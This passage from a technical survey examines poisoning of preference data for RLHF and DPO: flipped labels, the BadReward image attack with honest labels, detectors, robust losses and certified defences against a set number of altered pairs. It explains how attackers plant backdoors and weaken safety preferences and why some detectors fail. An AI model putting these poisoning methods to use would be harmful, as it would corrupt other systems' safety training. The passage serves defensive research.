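Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on training pair $i$, $L_{\text{val}}$ the loss on the validation set, and $H$ the curvature of the training loss. A positive value means giving the pair more weight would make the model worse on the trusted examples. This is the leverage calculation, but it measures movement in a direction the developer cares about. It can rank a moderately surprising label above a very surprising one if the first does more damage.

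*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* reports two tests, each on 15,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF. The researchers flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers in one test and 4.17% to favour sycophantic answers in the other. Influence scores detected the flipped labels better than GPT-4o and several outlier detectors did.

The researchers then applied the method to the original dataset, which nobody had deliberately altered. Human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged pairs to be mislabelled. How well the method worked depends on how many mislabelled pairs a random sample would contain. That number could also be high, since Anthropic's own researchers disagreed with the crowdworkers 37% of the time.

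The main weakness is the validation set. The researchers used 2,629 trusted pairs in which the better answer was also short to find the length bias, and 171 pairs in which the better answer was helpful and objective to find sycophancy. Both sets suited the bias the researchers had planted. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker wants has to guess, and a backdoor would probably have almost no influence on a validation set that never contains its cue.

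### Auditing by feature

The safety features that Shi and colleagues used to choose which labels to flip can also help clean a dataset, because swapping a pair's label reverses the sign of its safety score. Their attack flipped the highest-scoring pairs, so an auditor whose features came from a clean model would find those pairs at the bottom of the ranking.

Shi and colleagues tested the cleaning step on their original data, which had no deliberately flipped labels, so they report no detection or false-alarm rates. They removed between 2% and 10% of the pairs, starting with the lowest-scoring, and retrained their reward models. The table gives safety accuracy on RewardBench.

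| Pairs removed | 1B, lowest safety score | 1B, by reward gap | 1B, random | 3B, lowest safety score | 3B, by reward gap | 3B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| 2% | 93.1 | 92.7 | 92.6 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 94.6 |
| 4% | 94.2 | 92.8 | 93.0 | 96.5 | 94.5 | 94.3 |
| 10% | 93.4 | 92.2 | 91.2 | 95.8 | 94.3 | 94.1 |

Removing 4% of the data by safety score worked best for both models and eliminated almost a third of the larger model's errors. The smaller model's accuracy rose by 1.9 points, but that gain is less certain because removing data at random raised its accuracy by up to 0.7 points and lowered it by up to 1.1. Even so, filtering by safety score beat random removal at every level. Filtering by reward gap barely helped.

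Shi and colleagues attribute the weaker results at higher levels to the loss of rare but informative boundary cases. For example, the pair about how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story has a sensible label but a negative safety score. A filter that removes low-scoring pairs would tend to throw out the examples that teach a model when not to refuse.

### Altered inputs with honest labels

All these methods look for a mismatch between a label and the answers it compares. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes BadReward, an attack on image generators that creates no such mismatch. The attacker submits pairs of images for honest annotators to label. One image in each pair is plainly better, so the annotators prefer it. But the attacker has altered its pixels slightly, so that the image encoder inside the reward model registers a concept that people don't see. Training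 on the honest label then teaches the reward model to favour that concept.

With 2% of the pairs poisoned, the attack made image generators produce the attacker's concept in up to 97% of images for the targeted prompts. In a small blind study, three annotators judged each of 120 altered pairs. They reproduced the intended label 92% of the time and flagged less than 1% of the pairs as odd.

Duan and colleagues tried six automatic detectors. For each detector they report AUROC, the chance that it scores a random poisoned pair as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would get 0.5. They also counted how many poisoned pairs each detector caught when it was set to flag 1% or 5% of clean pairs.

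| What the detector examined | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred image's features, distance from the average | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Preferred image's features, isolation forest | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Difference between the images' features, distance | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Difference between the images' features, isolation forest | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
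| Preferred image's reward | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Reward gap | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

(An isolation forest scores an example by how easily random cuts through the data separate it from the rest.)

The two reward detectors used a reward model trained only on clean data, which few developers would have. Even so, at a 5% false-alarm rate, the better one caught 8.6% of the poisoned pairs. In a dataset of about 45,000 clean pairs and 900 poisoned ones, that means discarding roughly 2,200 clean pairs to remove 77 poisoned ones. The other, the reward gap, had a higher AUROC but at that setting caught slightly less than the 5% expected from guessing. The best detector overall may have done well partly because the poisoned images happened to come from one image generator and the clean ones from many others.

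A second judge can expose a flipped label on a near-unanimous pair, because almost anyone would disagree with it. This check fails against BadReward, where a second judge would confirm the label. Strong agreement even helps the attacker, since Duan and colleagues deliberately used pairs with a wide difference in quality, and those pairs survive a filter for clear preferences.

Text can't be altered invisibly the way an image's pixels can, but an attacker who writes new pairs can get a similar result by putting the target content in an answer that honest judges would choose anyway. *Best-of-Venom* describes detection as ineffective against its injected pairs because the poisoned preferences look too much like ordinary ones. It reports more success from training the reward model and the language model on separate data, which doesn't require detecting the poisoned pairs.

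## Can training give extreme preferences less influence?

A developer who can't find the altered labels can still change the training loss so that each has less influence. Under the ordinary DPO loss, flipping one of 100 labels moves the score gap by 0.70 if the labels were split 99–1, but by 0.04 if they were split 50–50. Label smoothing narrows that difference, and a squared loss removes it. Other losses designed for random labelling errors can make strong preferences more extreme.

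### Label smoothing

Label smoothing trains on each label as if it had a small chance of being wrong. Write $L(A,B)$ for the ordinary loss when the label says that $A$ beats $B$. With a smoothing rate $\varepsilon$, the loss becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w,y_l)+\varepsilon\,L(y_l,y_w).$$

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) traces the use of label smoothing in DPO to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, who called the method conservative DPO.

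This is DPO's average loss if a random share $\varepsilon$ of the labels were flipped, so the developer is in effect softening every preference in advance. Even if all the judges agree, the loss is lowest at a gap of only $\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 4.6 when $\varepsilon$ is 1% and 2.2 when it is 10%.

At a rate of 10%, flipping one of 100 labels moves the gap by 0.08 on a 99–1 pair and by 0.03 on a tied one. The ratio between these effects is now about two and a half, down from eighteen. Each flip pushes 20% less than before, but most of the protection comes from curvature. A 99–1 pair now has a gap of 2.1 instead of 4.6, and the loss curves about ten times as strongly there, so the same push moves the gap less.

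Smoothing also weakens the attack through a third answer, although it doesn't increase the number of flips required. In the bleach example with votes of 99–1 and 98–2, two flips still reverse the order of the two warnings. But with smoothing, the inferred chance that the full warning wins falls from 52% to 48%, rather than from 67% to 40%. At $\beta=0.1$, the policy's chance of writing the full warning falls from 69% to 32%, rather than from 99.9% to 1.5%.

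The smoothing rate is hard to choose. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found noise in 20% to 40% of preference labels. Smoothing at those rates would cap every preference at 60% to 80%, including the preference against mixing bleach with ammonia. Much of that noise is probably disagreement about responses of similar quality, so a rate that suits the average pair is far too high for a pair on which nearly everyone agrees.

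Smoothing has also done poorly in DPO tests. Chowdhury and colleagues used 10,000 pairs to train GPT-2-large, an older OpenAI model, to write positive film reviews, after flipping 40% of the labels at random. The average reward was 0.83 with smoothing and 0.88 with plain DPO, compared with 0.99 for DPO on clean labels. In RLHF, however, smoothing the reward model's labels raised the final reward from 0.78 to 0.87.

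### A squared loss

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace the problem to the use of log-odds. On that scale, raising an answer's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. When all the labels for a pair agree, as they must if there is only one, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' rewards is infinite. The optimal policy then gives the losing answer zero probability, however strong the KL penalty.

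They add that RLHF partly avoids this in practice, because developers regularise their reward models, which keeps the gap finite. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the probability of winning itself instead of its log-odds. In the form that Chowdhury and colleagues give, the loss on one pair is

$$\left(z-\tfrac12\right)^2,$$

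where $z$ is the DPO score gap, winner minus loser. (It no longer equals the log-odds of the judges' choice.) If a share $p$ of the labels favours the first answer, the average loss is lowest at $z=p-\tfrac12$. Flipping one of $n$ labels therefore moves the gap by exactly $1/n$ at every level of agreement. With 100 votes, that is 0.01 for a 99–1 pair and 0.01 for a tied one.

The same holds when a log-linear policy is trained on many pairs. The curvature of a squared loss doesn't depend on the gap, so a near-unanimous pair constrains the parameters as strongly as a close one with the same features. Near-unanimity therefore gives an attacker no extra leverage.

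IPO's drawback is that it tightly limits how far training can shift the model, even when a preference is unanimous. A unanimous pair fitted alone has a gap of only 0.5, so at $\beta=0.1$ training can multiply the starting model's odds by at most $e^5$, or about 148.

The squared loss also removes the limit on how hard one example can pull the model. Under the logistic loss, a label that contradicts the model pulls at most twice as hard as a label on a tied pair, however wide the gap. Under the squared loss, it pulls 11 times as hard when the recorded winner trails by 5. A few pairs with unusually large gaps could therefore dominate training, and long answers are one likely source of such gaps.

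In the film review test, IPO's reward was 0.82, slightly below smoothing's. But the preferences in that test were flipped at random and at a very high rate, while IPO's advantage relates to which pairs an attacker chooses to flip.

### Correcting for random errors

Chowdhury and colleagues' own method, robust DPO, works in the opposite direction from smoothing. It subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

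$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

If labels flip at random at a known rate $\varepsilon$, the average of this loss over the flips equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. For example, random flips at 10% would turn a 99% preference into 89.2%, and the correction restores the 99%.

Robust DPO's correction for flipped labels widens the fitted gap between two responses and makes it more sensitive to each flip. On a pair with a recorded vote of 89–11, plain DPO fits a gap of 2.1, and flipping one vote changes it by 0.10. Robust DPO with an assumed flip rate of 10% fits a gap of 4.4, and flipping one vote changes it by 0.71. At that rate, if more than 90% of the labels agree, no finite gap minimises robust DPO's loss. Chowdhury and colleagues' theorem avoids this by limiting the size of the model's weights.

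They prove that the policy's error shrinks with more data at the usual rate, multiplied by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Reaching a given accuracy takes about 1.6 times as many pairs as it would with clean labels when 10% of the labels are flipped, and 25 times as many at 40%. In their film review test, robust DPO achieved 0.99, matching training on clean labels. On the original HH-RLHF labels, with $\varepsilon$ set to 10%, it improved Llama 2 7B's win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for plain DPO and 39% for smoothing.

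The proof doesn't cover an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. Suppose the 1,000 hazard pairs from earlier are part of a dataset of 10,000. Flipping 90 of their labels lowers the warning's share from 99% to 90%, but the overall flip rate is only 0.9%. A developer who knew that rate exactly and used it in robust DPO would raise the share only to 91%. Setting the rate to 9% would bring the share back to about 99%, but it would also raise a genuine 90% preference elsewhere in the data to about 99%.

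*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes a method that estimates a separate flip rate for each preference pair. The method gives a pair no weight if its estimated rate is 50%, and can reverse the label if the rate is higher. Luo and colleagues point out that the method's statistical guarantee depends on having the right model of how flips occur. An attacker can choose flips that don't follow that model.

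### Discounting surprising labels

Another approach is to give less weight to labels that the model finds unlikely. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, propose Dr. DPO, short for distributionally robustifying DPO. Its loss is

$$-\beta'\log\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(z)^{1/\beta'}\right],$$

where $\beta'$ controls how strongly it discounts surprising labels. At the default setting of 1, training maximises the average probability that the model gives to the recorded labels, instead of the average log-probability. One label with a probability of 1% costs plain DPO a great deal, but it barely changes an average of probabilities.

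Among datasets close to the recorded one, the formula selects the one that the model fits best. Wu and colleagues describe this as preparing for the worst case, but it is the opposite. Selecting the best-fitting dataset is useful when the poorly fitting labels are false. In their example with two pairs, the model gives one label a probability of 90% and the other 37%. With $\beta'$ at 0.1, the first gets almost all the weight.

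A loss that gives surprising labels less weight protects near-unanimous preferences that the model has already learned correctly. Once the model predicts a pair's preferred response with 99% probability, flipping one of that pair's labels pushes the gap between the two responses only about a twenty-fifth as hard as flipping a label on a tied pair. Under plain DPO, the two pushes are equal. If the model fits the attacker's labels first, however, the honest labels are the surprising ones and get less weight.

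With the default setting, a model trained to the end also becomes certain of the majority's answer, however small the majority. When 51 of 100 labels favour an answer, the average probability the model gives the labels is highest if it is certain of that answer. The table compares the losses for a single pair with 100 votes.

| Loss | Best gap at 99–1 | Change after one flip, 99–1 | Change after one flip, 50–50 |
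|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.60 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Smoothing at 1% | 3.90 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Smoothing at 10% | 2.11 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| IPO | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Robust DPO at 10% | infinite | none | 0.05 |
| Dr. DPO, default | infinite | none | from undecided to infinite |

Dr. DPO thus moves the weak point from near-unanimous votes to close ones. The effect would be milder in practice because training stops well before any gap becomes infinite.

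Wu and colleagues flipped labels in HH-RLHF at random, then compared these losses by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with each one. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model scores the answer labeled as preferred higher than the other. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the preferred answer in the dataset.

| Loss | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 20% flipped | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
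|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 61.3% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Label smoothing | 63.5% | 61.5% | 55.3% | 51.5% | 45.7% |
| Robust DPO | 64.4% | 62.5% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

IPO was also more accurate than DPO on average, but its win rate without added flips was lower, at 50.8%. Dr. DPO was consistently about three points more accurate than DPO. The win rates are harder to trust, because Dr. DPO's win rate rose by five points when 40% of the labels were flipped, while its accuracy fell by seven.

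### Newer comparisons

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) present DPO-PRO in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*. The method trains a model for the worst case, in which an imagined adversary shifts $q$, the share of judges preferring an answer, by up to $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$. With $\rho=0.1$, the adversary can shift $q$ by 16 percentage points when judges are evenly split, by three when 99% agree, and not at all when they are unanimous.

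Even the three-point shift matters when a preference is nearly certain, because it lowers the best gap on a 99–1 pair from 4.6 to 3.1. But with only one label per pair, $q$ is always 0 or 1 and the method reduces to plain DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest getting finer shares by asking an AI judge the same question repeatedly or by converting a reward model's scores.

On UltraFeedback with Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, three settings of DPO-PRO had win rates of 33–35% under 30% label noise, below DPO's 36% and Dr. DPO's 39%. Under 60% noise, DPO-PRO led with 28–29%, while DPO had 27% and Dr. DPO 26%. At that level most labels are reversed, so a method can do better by learning less from them. Dr. DPO fell from first to last, as one would expect with a loss that favors the majority of labels.

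Luo and colleagues' reliability weights did better against random flips. In their October 2026 tests, the trained model's win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%. It matched that of the strongest recent method and exceeded that of plain DPO trained on clean labels. Their theory also comes closer to covering an attacker, since it allows the choice of flipped pairs to depend on the answers' features. However, it requires a good first fit and preferences that grow stronger as the dataset grows.

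In the same month, Yang and colleagues wrote that existing robust DPO research mainly addresses random noise or shifts in the data. They describe their method as the first designed for strategically chosen flips of preference labels. It discards or downweights the pairs whose flips could influence training most.

### Does ranking three answers help?

Xu and Kankanhalli suggest asking judges to rank three or more answers instead of comparing two. The usual model for such rankings is Plackett-Luce, which extends Bradley-Terry. Each answer's probability of ranking first is proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, and the same rule applies to the remaining answers for second place, and so on.

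They measure how quickly the probability of one ranking changes with the probability of another, and calculate the area in which the rate is greater than $M$:

$$\frac{\beta_{\mathrm{PL}}^2}{6\alpha M^2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is above 1 and $\beta_{\mathrm{PL}}$ is below 1, and both depend on the scores of the other answers. ($\beta_{\mathrm{PL}}$ is unrelated to DPO's $\beta$.) For $M=2$ the area is at most 4.2%, compared with 7.4% for Bradley-Terry. Adding answers raises $\alpha$ and lowers $\beta_{\mathrm{PL}}$, so the area shrinks further. Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that longer rankings make a model more robust but cost more to collect.

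But these areas can't be compared directly. In the pairwise case, the two recorded probabilities can each take any value from 0 to 1, so the possible pairs of values fill a whole square. The two ranking probabilities belong to mutually exclusive outcomes, so they can't add up to more than 1, and the possible pairs fill only half the square. As a share of the possible area, the limit for $M=2$ is 8.3%, slightly more than the Bradley-Terry figure.

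The formula also holds $\alpha$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{PL}}$ fixed while the two probabilities vary. But with three answers, fixing $\alpha$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{PL}}$ fixes every score gap, so the two probabilities can take only one pair of values.

The bleach example shows how misleading the comparison can be. If each warning beats the dangerous recommendation 99% of the time and the two warnings tie, the pairwise rate of change is 25. In the three-answer model, one ranking puts the full warning first and the recommendation last, and a second moves the recommendation to the top. The probability of the first ranking changes at a rate of about 98 with respect to the probability of the second. But the second ranking has a probability of only 0.25%, so even a tiny absolute change in that probability is a large relative change.

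A fairer test compares the same quantity in both models: the probability that one answer ranks above another. In Plackett-Luce, this probability depends only on the two answers' scores, through the same logistic curve as in Bradley-Terry. The inferred preference between the two warnings is therefore exactly as sensitive in Plackett-Luce as in Bradley-Terry to how strongly each warning is preferred over the recommendation.

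Longer rankings can still help, because a judge who ranks all three answers has to compare the two warnings directly. The benefit comes from that extra comparison, which a developer could also collect by asking judges to compare answers in pairs.

### A rule that should be almost absolute

Xu and Kankanhalli's trade-off between representing strong preferences and keeping other predictions stable is awkward for a safety rule. Suppose 999 of 1,000 judges choose the bleach warning over the recommendation. As in an earlier example, the starting model is $e^{42}$ times as likely to give the recommendation as the warning, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

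| Loss | Added to the warning's log-odds | Chance that the policy writes the warning |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69 | over 99.99% |
| Smoothing at 1% | 45 | 95% |
| Smoothing at 10% | 22 | almost zero |
| IPO | 5 | almost zero |

Weakening the preference makes the rule easier to attack. Under plain DPO, an attacker must flip 14 of the 1,000 labels before the policy favours the recommendation, but with smoothing at 1%, the attacker needs to flip only four. Smoothing instead stabilises other comparisons, such as the one between the two warnings.

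Lowering $\beta$ restores the strength of extreme preferences, but it strengthens every other preference too. With IPO, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.011 for the policy to write the warning 95% of the time. That $\beta$ would also turn a 55–45 preference on a matter of taste into a policy that writes the more popular answer 99% of the time, if it started out equally likely to write either one.

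The trade-off is much milder if the model doesn't have to learn everything from the preference data. If earlier fine-tuning has already made the two bleach answers equally likely, smoothing at 10% still favors the warning by about three billion to one. A developer could also use a separate, narrow model with wide gaps for safety rules, and use weaker preferences for everything else. That would fit Xu and Kankanhalli's advice to choose according to the model's purpose.

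Someone has to decide how firm such a rule should be, because votes are a poor way to set this. It takes about 3,000 unanimous judgements to be 95% confident that fewer than one judge in 1,000 would disagree.

### Comparing acceptable answers directly

Direct votes between the two warnings stabilise their ranking without weakening the rule against the bleach recommendation, and a developer needs very few. When the warnings beat the recommendation by 99–1 and 98–2, those 200 votes give about as much information about which warning is better as three direct votes.

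Suppose six of nine judges comparing the warnings prefer the full one. Two flips against the recommendation then lower its chance of winning to 57% instead of 40%, so the order stays the same. With 30 direct votes split 20–10, the chance falls to 63%.

Filters that drop weak preferences, like Anthropic's for HH-RLHF and the one suggested for SHP, make the remaining labels cleaner but leave fewer close comparisons to constrain the scores.

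## Can the damage be bounded in advance?

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a particular output or move the model beyond a stated distance. Without one, a developer has to guess how much harm altered labels could do, even when the training loss reduces their effect. Existing certificates for preference data are weak. The first ones for language models trained with DPO cover at most nine changed pairs, and at that budget they rarely extend past the first word of an answer.

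### Split the data, then vote

The most general method does not depend on what the labels mean. A developer splits the dataset into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and has the models vote on every token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer. Researchers first used this method for classifiers, and *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapted it to language models.

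Suppose 20 models vote on how to begin an answer about mixing bleach with ammonia. Fourteen choose "Never", four choose "You" and two choose "Mix", so "Never" leads by ten. An attacker who changes one preference pair affects only the model trained on the part that contains it. At worst, that model switches from "Never" to "You", which makes the vote 13–5 and cuts the lead by two. After $k$ changes, the lead has fallen by at most $2k$, so the winner is safe if

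$$V_1-V_2\ge 2k+1,$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the votes for the top two tokens. A lead of ten therefore survives any four changes, while five could produce a 9–9 tie.

The rule that assigns pairs to parts has to ignore the labels. Otherwise, flipping a label could move a pair from one part to another and so affect two models.

The proof assumes that one changed pair gives the attacker complete control of the vote of the model trained on it. It therefore holds for both near-unanimous and close pairs, however much influence a flip has, and also covers softening and injection. Even if the data is already poisoned, the certified token is the one that the clean data would have produced, as long as the attacker changed no more than $k$ pairs.

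Strong agreement among judges can help the defender. If thousands of pairs teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, every part will contain plenty of them and the 20 models should vote alike. The models are more likely to disagree about a preference that divides the judges. Strong agreement loses this advantage on rare topics, since ten pairs about bleach would leave at least half of the parts with none.

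### Nine pairs out of 160,800

Twenty models can produce a lead of at most 20, so the largest budget that satisfies the inequality is nine pairs, or 0.0056% of HH-RLHF's 160,800. More generally, if each part contains $m$ pairs, the method can't certify against changes to more than about $1/(2m)$ of the data.

Ghitu and Wicker split HH-RLHF into 20 parts and used DPO to train three small language models on each. They tried a plain vote and a run-off, which adds a second round between the two leading tokens. The table shows how often the first token was certified and the average number of tokens certified from the start of an answer.

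| Model and voting rule | First token, $k=1$ | First token, $k=9$ | Certified length, $k=1$ | Certified length, $k=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, plain vote | 95% | 46% | 6.1 | 0.5 |
| OLMo-1B, run-off | 100% | 62% | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| Gemma2-2B, plain vote | 86% | 10% | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gemma2-2B, run-off | 100% | 42% | 8.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen1.5-4B, plain vote | 92% | 23% | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen1.5-4B, run-off | 100% | 54% | 8.0 | 1.3 |

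Under the plain vote, a certificate for nine changes requires all 20 models to agree. The first token is especially important because many attacks on a model's safety training work by making a response open with agreement instead of refusal. Still, eight tokens is only about half a sentence, even with a budget of one changed pair.

The certificates measure how well the models agree, not how well aligned they are. All 20 start from the same model, so they would agree and get excellent certificates even if they learned nothing from the preference data. Ghitu and Wicker found something similar when the models voted on five tokens at a time, with later phrases getting stronger certificates. They attribute this to models falling back on stock refusals, a tendency that was stronger when each part had little data. The alignment experiments don't measure how useful the answers were, so any loss of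 usefulness is unknown.

### Ruling out one harmful answer

A guarantee that no token will change is stricter than most developers need. In Ghitu and Wicker's example, an answer about bleach is equally safe whether it begins with "You" or "To", as long as it doesn't go on to recommend mixing bleach with ammonia. They therefore also calculate how many changes to the training data an attacker needs to produce one specified harmful continuation.

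Making a harmful token win usually takes more changes than disrupting the vote. Suppose three harmless tokens have eight, six and six votes, and the harmful token has none. Changing one vote can tie the top two at seven each, so the winner has no certificate. But the harmful token needs five changed votes even to tie the others at five each.

Ghitu and Wicker took their harmful continuations from replies in HH-RLHF that were helpful but potentially unsafe. With one changed pair, they could certify for every prompt that the answer would not start with the harmful reply's first token. With nine changed pairs, they could certify this for 55% of prompts with OLMo-1B, 39% with Qwen1.5-4B and 26% with Gemma2-2B. The certified length was 20 to 25 tokens for one change and eight or nine tokens for nine changes. They made the test harder for the defender by assuming at each step that the model had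 already written the preceding part of the harmful reply.

A certificate of this kind covers one exact string. Proving that a model won't write "mix bleach with ammonia" doesn't rule out "combine ammonia and bleach", which would be just as useful to an attacker.

Ghitu and Wicker also calculate a collective certificate, which limits how many of 100 answers an attacker can change with the same limited set of changes. It protects 93–99% of first tokens against nine changes, which is much better than the results for single prompts and hard to reconcile with them. With OLMo-1B and seven changes, 17% of prompts had no individual certificate, yet the collective figure is 100%. An attacker could use all seven changes on one of those prompts, so at least one answer in 100 should be vulnerable if the individual certificates are as tight as Ghitu and Wicker say. The discrepancy may come from the printed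 formula, which lets the attacker exploit only models that already vote for the harmful token. The paper's explanation describes the reverse.

### A larger attack, and more parts

Voting also helped against an attack far larger than the certified budget. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, using PoisonBench's method for making a model mention a chosen entity when a cue appears. In the worst case, the attack raised the rate of such mentions by 49 percentage points in a single model and by 6 points in the 20-model vote. Voting reduced the effect in all 24 comparisons.

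The certificate can't explain this, because 10% of HH-RLHF is about 16,000 pairs, or 800 in every part. The training schedule might explain it, since each of the 20 models took 250 steps while the single model took 5,000, and the backdoor may not have had time to form. A single model trained for 250 steps on one part would have shown how much of the protection came from voting.

Proving protection against realistic attacks requires many more parts. In an earlier experiment, altering 212 of 42,537 pairs planted a backdoor through DPO. A certificate against 212 changes needs at least 425 parts, which leaves 100 pairs in each. Covering the roughly 2,100 alterations that worked against RLHF would need over 4,200 parts, with about ten pairs in each.

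Parts of 100 examples can be large enough for a narrow task. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 parts and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each to choose among 150 tools. The median certificate was 249 changes, or 0.5% of the data, which is the most that 500 votes allow. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training. However, this was supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, and it is probably much harder to learn from only 100 comparisons which of two open-ended replies people prefer.

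Training all 500 models took less than two hours on one graphics processor, but using them takes a lot of computation. Running them one after another took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but not the extra computation. When the researchers trained only the last three layers of each model, so that the models could share the rest, responses came about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate fell to 163 changes.

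A developer may be able to cover more changed labels with less computation by putting all of one annotator's labels in the same part, since the proof depends on how many parts an attacker can reach. Twenty parts would then protect against any nine dishonest annotators, however many labels each of them changed. This would suit HH-RLHF, where about 20 people supplied most of the data. The models might agree less often, though, because each would learn from a small group of annotators with its own tastes.

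### Certificates for flips alone

A proof that covers only label flips can give a stronger guarantee, at least for simple models. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) certifies classifiers by finding which class is predicted most often when training labels are flipped at random. Because the result already allows for so many random flips, a few deliberate ones barely change it.

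In one test, a classifier was trained on 13,007 images to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Its certified accuracy, the share of test images it was guaranteed to classify correctly, was 89% with up to 100 flipped training labels, 75% with up to 500 and 41% with up to 2,000. Under a real attack with the same numbers of flips, an undefended classifier's accuracy was 92%, 47% and less than 1%. The protection lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when only one label was flipped.

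A preference pair is also a choice between two classes, so the same idea might work for a reward model with fixed features. It would certify only the reward model's predicted preferences, not what a language model writes.

### When no set of flips can reach the target

Other guarantees apply to a single model and use the geometry of its training data. Yang and colleagues' paper on attacks gives two conditions under which no choice of $K$ flips can bring a log-linear DPO policy to a particular target. In this setting, each flip adds a fixed vector to the gradient, so the target is unreachable if no $K$ of those vectors add up to the change it requires.

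Let $g^\dagger$ be the clean gradient at the target, which the flips have to cancel to within $\epsilon$. Let $V$ be the matrix whose columns are the flip vectors, and $B$ the length of the longest one. The coherence $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine between any two of them, so it is 0 if they are all perpendicular and 1 if any two lie along the same line. The attack is impossible if

$$\|g^\dagger\|_2-\epsilon>\sqrt K\,\|V\|_2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \big(\|g^\dagger\|_2-\epsilon\big)^2>B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big).$$

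For the first condition, the attacker's choice can be written as a vector with $K$ ones and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length $\sqrt K$, and $V$ can stretch any vector by a factor of at most $\|V\|_2$. The second condition comes from expanding the squared length of the sum of $K$ vectors, which gives $K$ squared lengths of at most $B^2$ each and $K(K-1)$ inner products between different vectors of at most $\mu B^2$ each.

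In the earlier example of 1,000 hazard pairs, an attacker needed 90 flips to lower the warning's chance of winning from 99% to 90%. The clean gradient at that target has length 9, and each flip contributes 0.1. All the vectors point the same way, so $\mu=1$ and the second condition rules out every attack with 89 flips or fewer, which is the tightest possible bound. The first condition is much weaker here and rules out only attacks with eight flips or fewer.

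If the flips all pointed in perpendicular directions, cancelling a gradient of the same length would take at least 8,100 flips. Real data can't come close to that, because with 160,000 pairs and 384 features, the coherence must be at least 0.05 however the vectors are arranged. Coherence is also a maximum over the whole dataset, so two nearly identical comparisons are enough to push it close to 1. The second condition then adds little to the paper's simple lower bound on flips.

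These certificates are weaker for strong preferences when an attacker only wants to soften the preference. Lowering the hazard gap by 2.4 from its starting value of 4.6 produces the gradient of length 9. The same reduction starting from a tie would produce a gradient of length 42, and the second condition would then rule out attacks with up to 416 flips.

A developer also has to specify the target in advance. The tolerance $\epsilon$ extends the proof to a small neighbourhood around that target, but an attacker may have many acceptable targets, and the developer has to check each one separately.

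### Trim-K and its guarantee

The October 2026 paper on defences by Yang and colleagues removes the need to name a target. Their method, Trim-K, gives each pair a score

$$s_i=\beta\|v_i\|_2,$$

where $v_i$ is the difference between the two answers' features. This is the length of the vector that a flip would add to the gradient. Flipping a label reverses $v_i$ without changing its length, so a developer can calculate every score correctly from poisoned data. Trim-K then discards the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest.

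A gentler version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps every pair but reduces the weight of the top $K$, with the highest-scoring pair weighted least. Neither version is designed to identify altered labels, and the score does not use the judges' agreement.

The guarantee compares a model trained by Trim-K on poisoned data with one trained by ordinary DPO on clean data. For any attack of up to $K$ flips among $N$ pairs, the distance between their weights is at most

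$$\frac{1}{\beta^2\,c\,\lambda_{\min}}\left[\frac{K\delta+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{K\delta}{N-K}\right].$$

Here $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score and $\delta$ is the highest score among the pairs that remain. The first fraction in the brackets accounts for the honest information lost with the discarded pairs, and the second accounts for flips among the remaining pairs. $\lambda_{\min}$ is small if the remaining pairs contain little information about some direction in feature space.

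Strong preferences affect the bound through the remaining term, $c$, which is the smallest value of $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$ for any remaining pair, at any weights that training might reach. This value is 25 times smaller at a gap of 4.6 than at a gap of zero. The limit on how far the weights can move becomes 25 times looser, and the paper's limit on the KL divergence between the two policies, which depends on the square of $c$, becomes more than 600 times looser. Because $c$ is a minimum, a single near-certain pair is enough to loosen both limits this much. The curvature that restricts the weights is a sum over all pairs, so the bound can be much too pessimistic.

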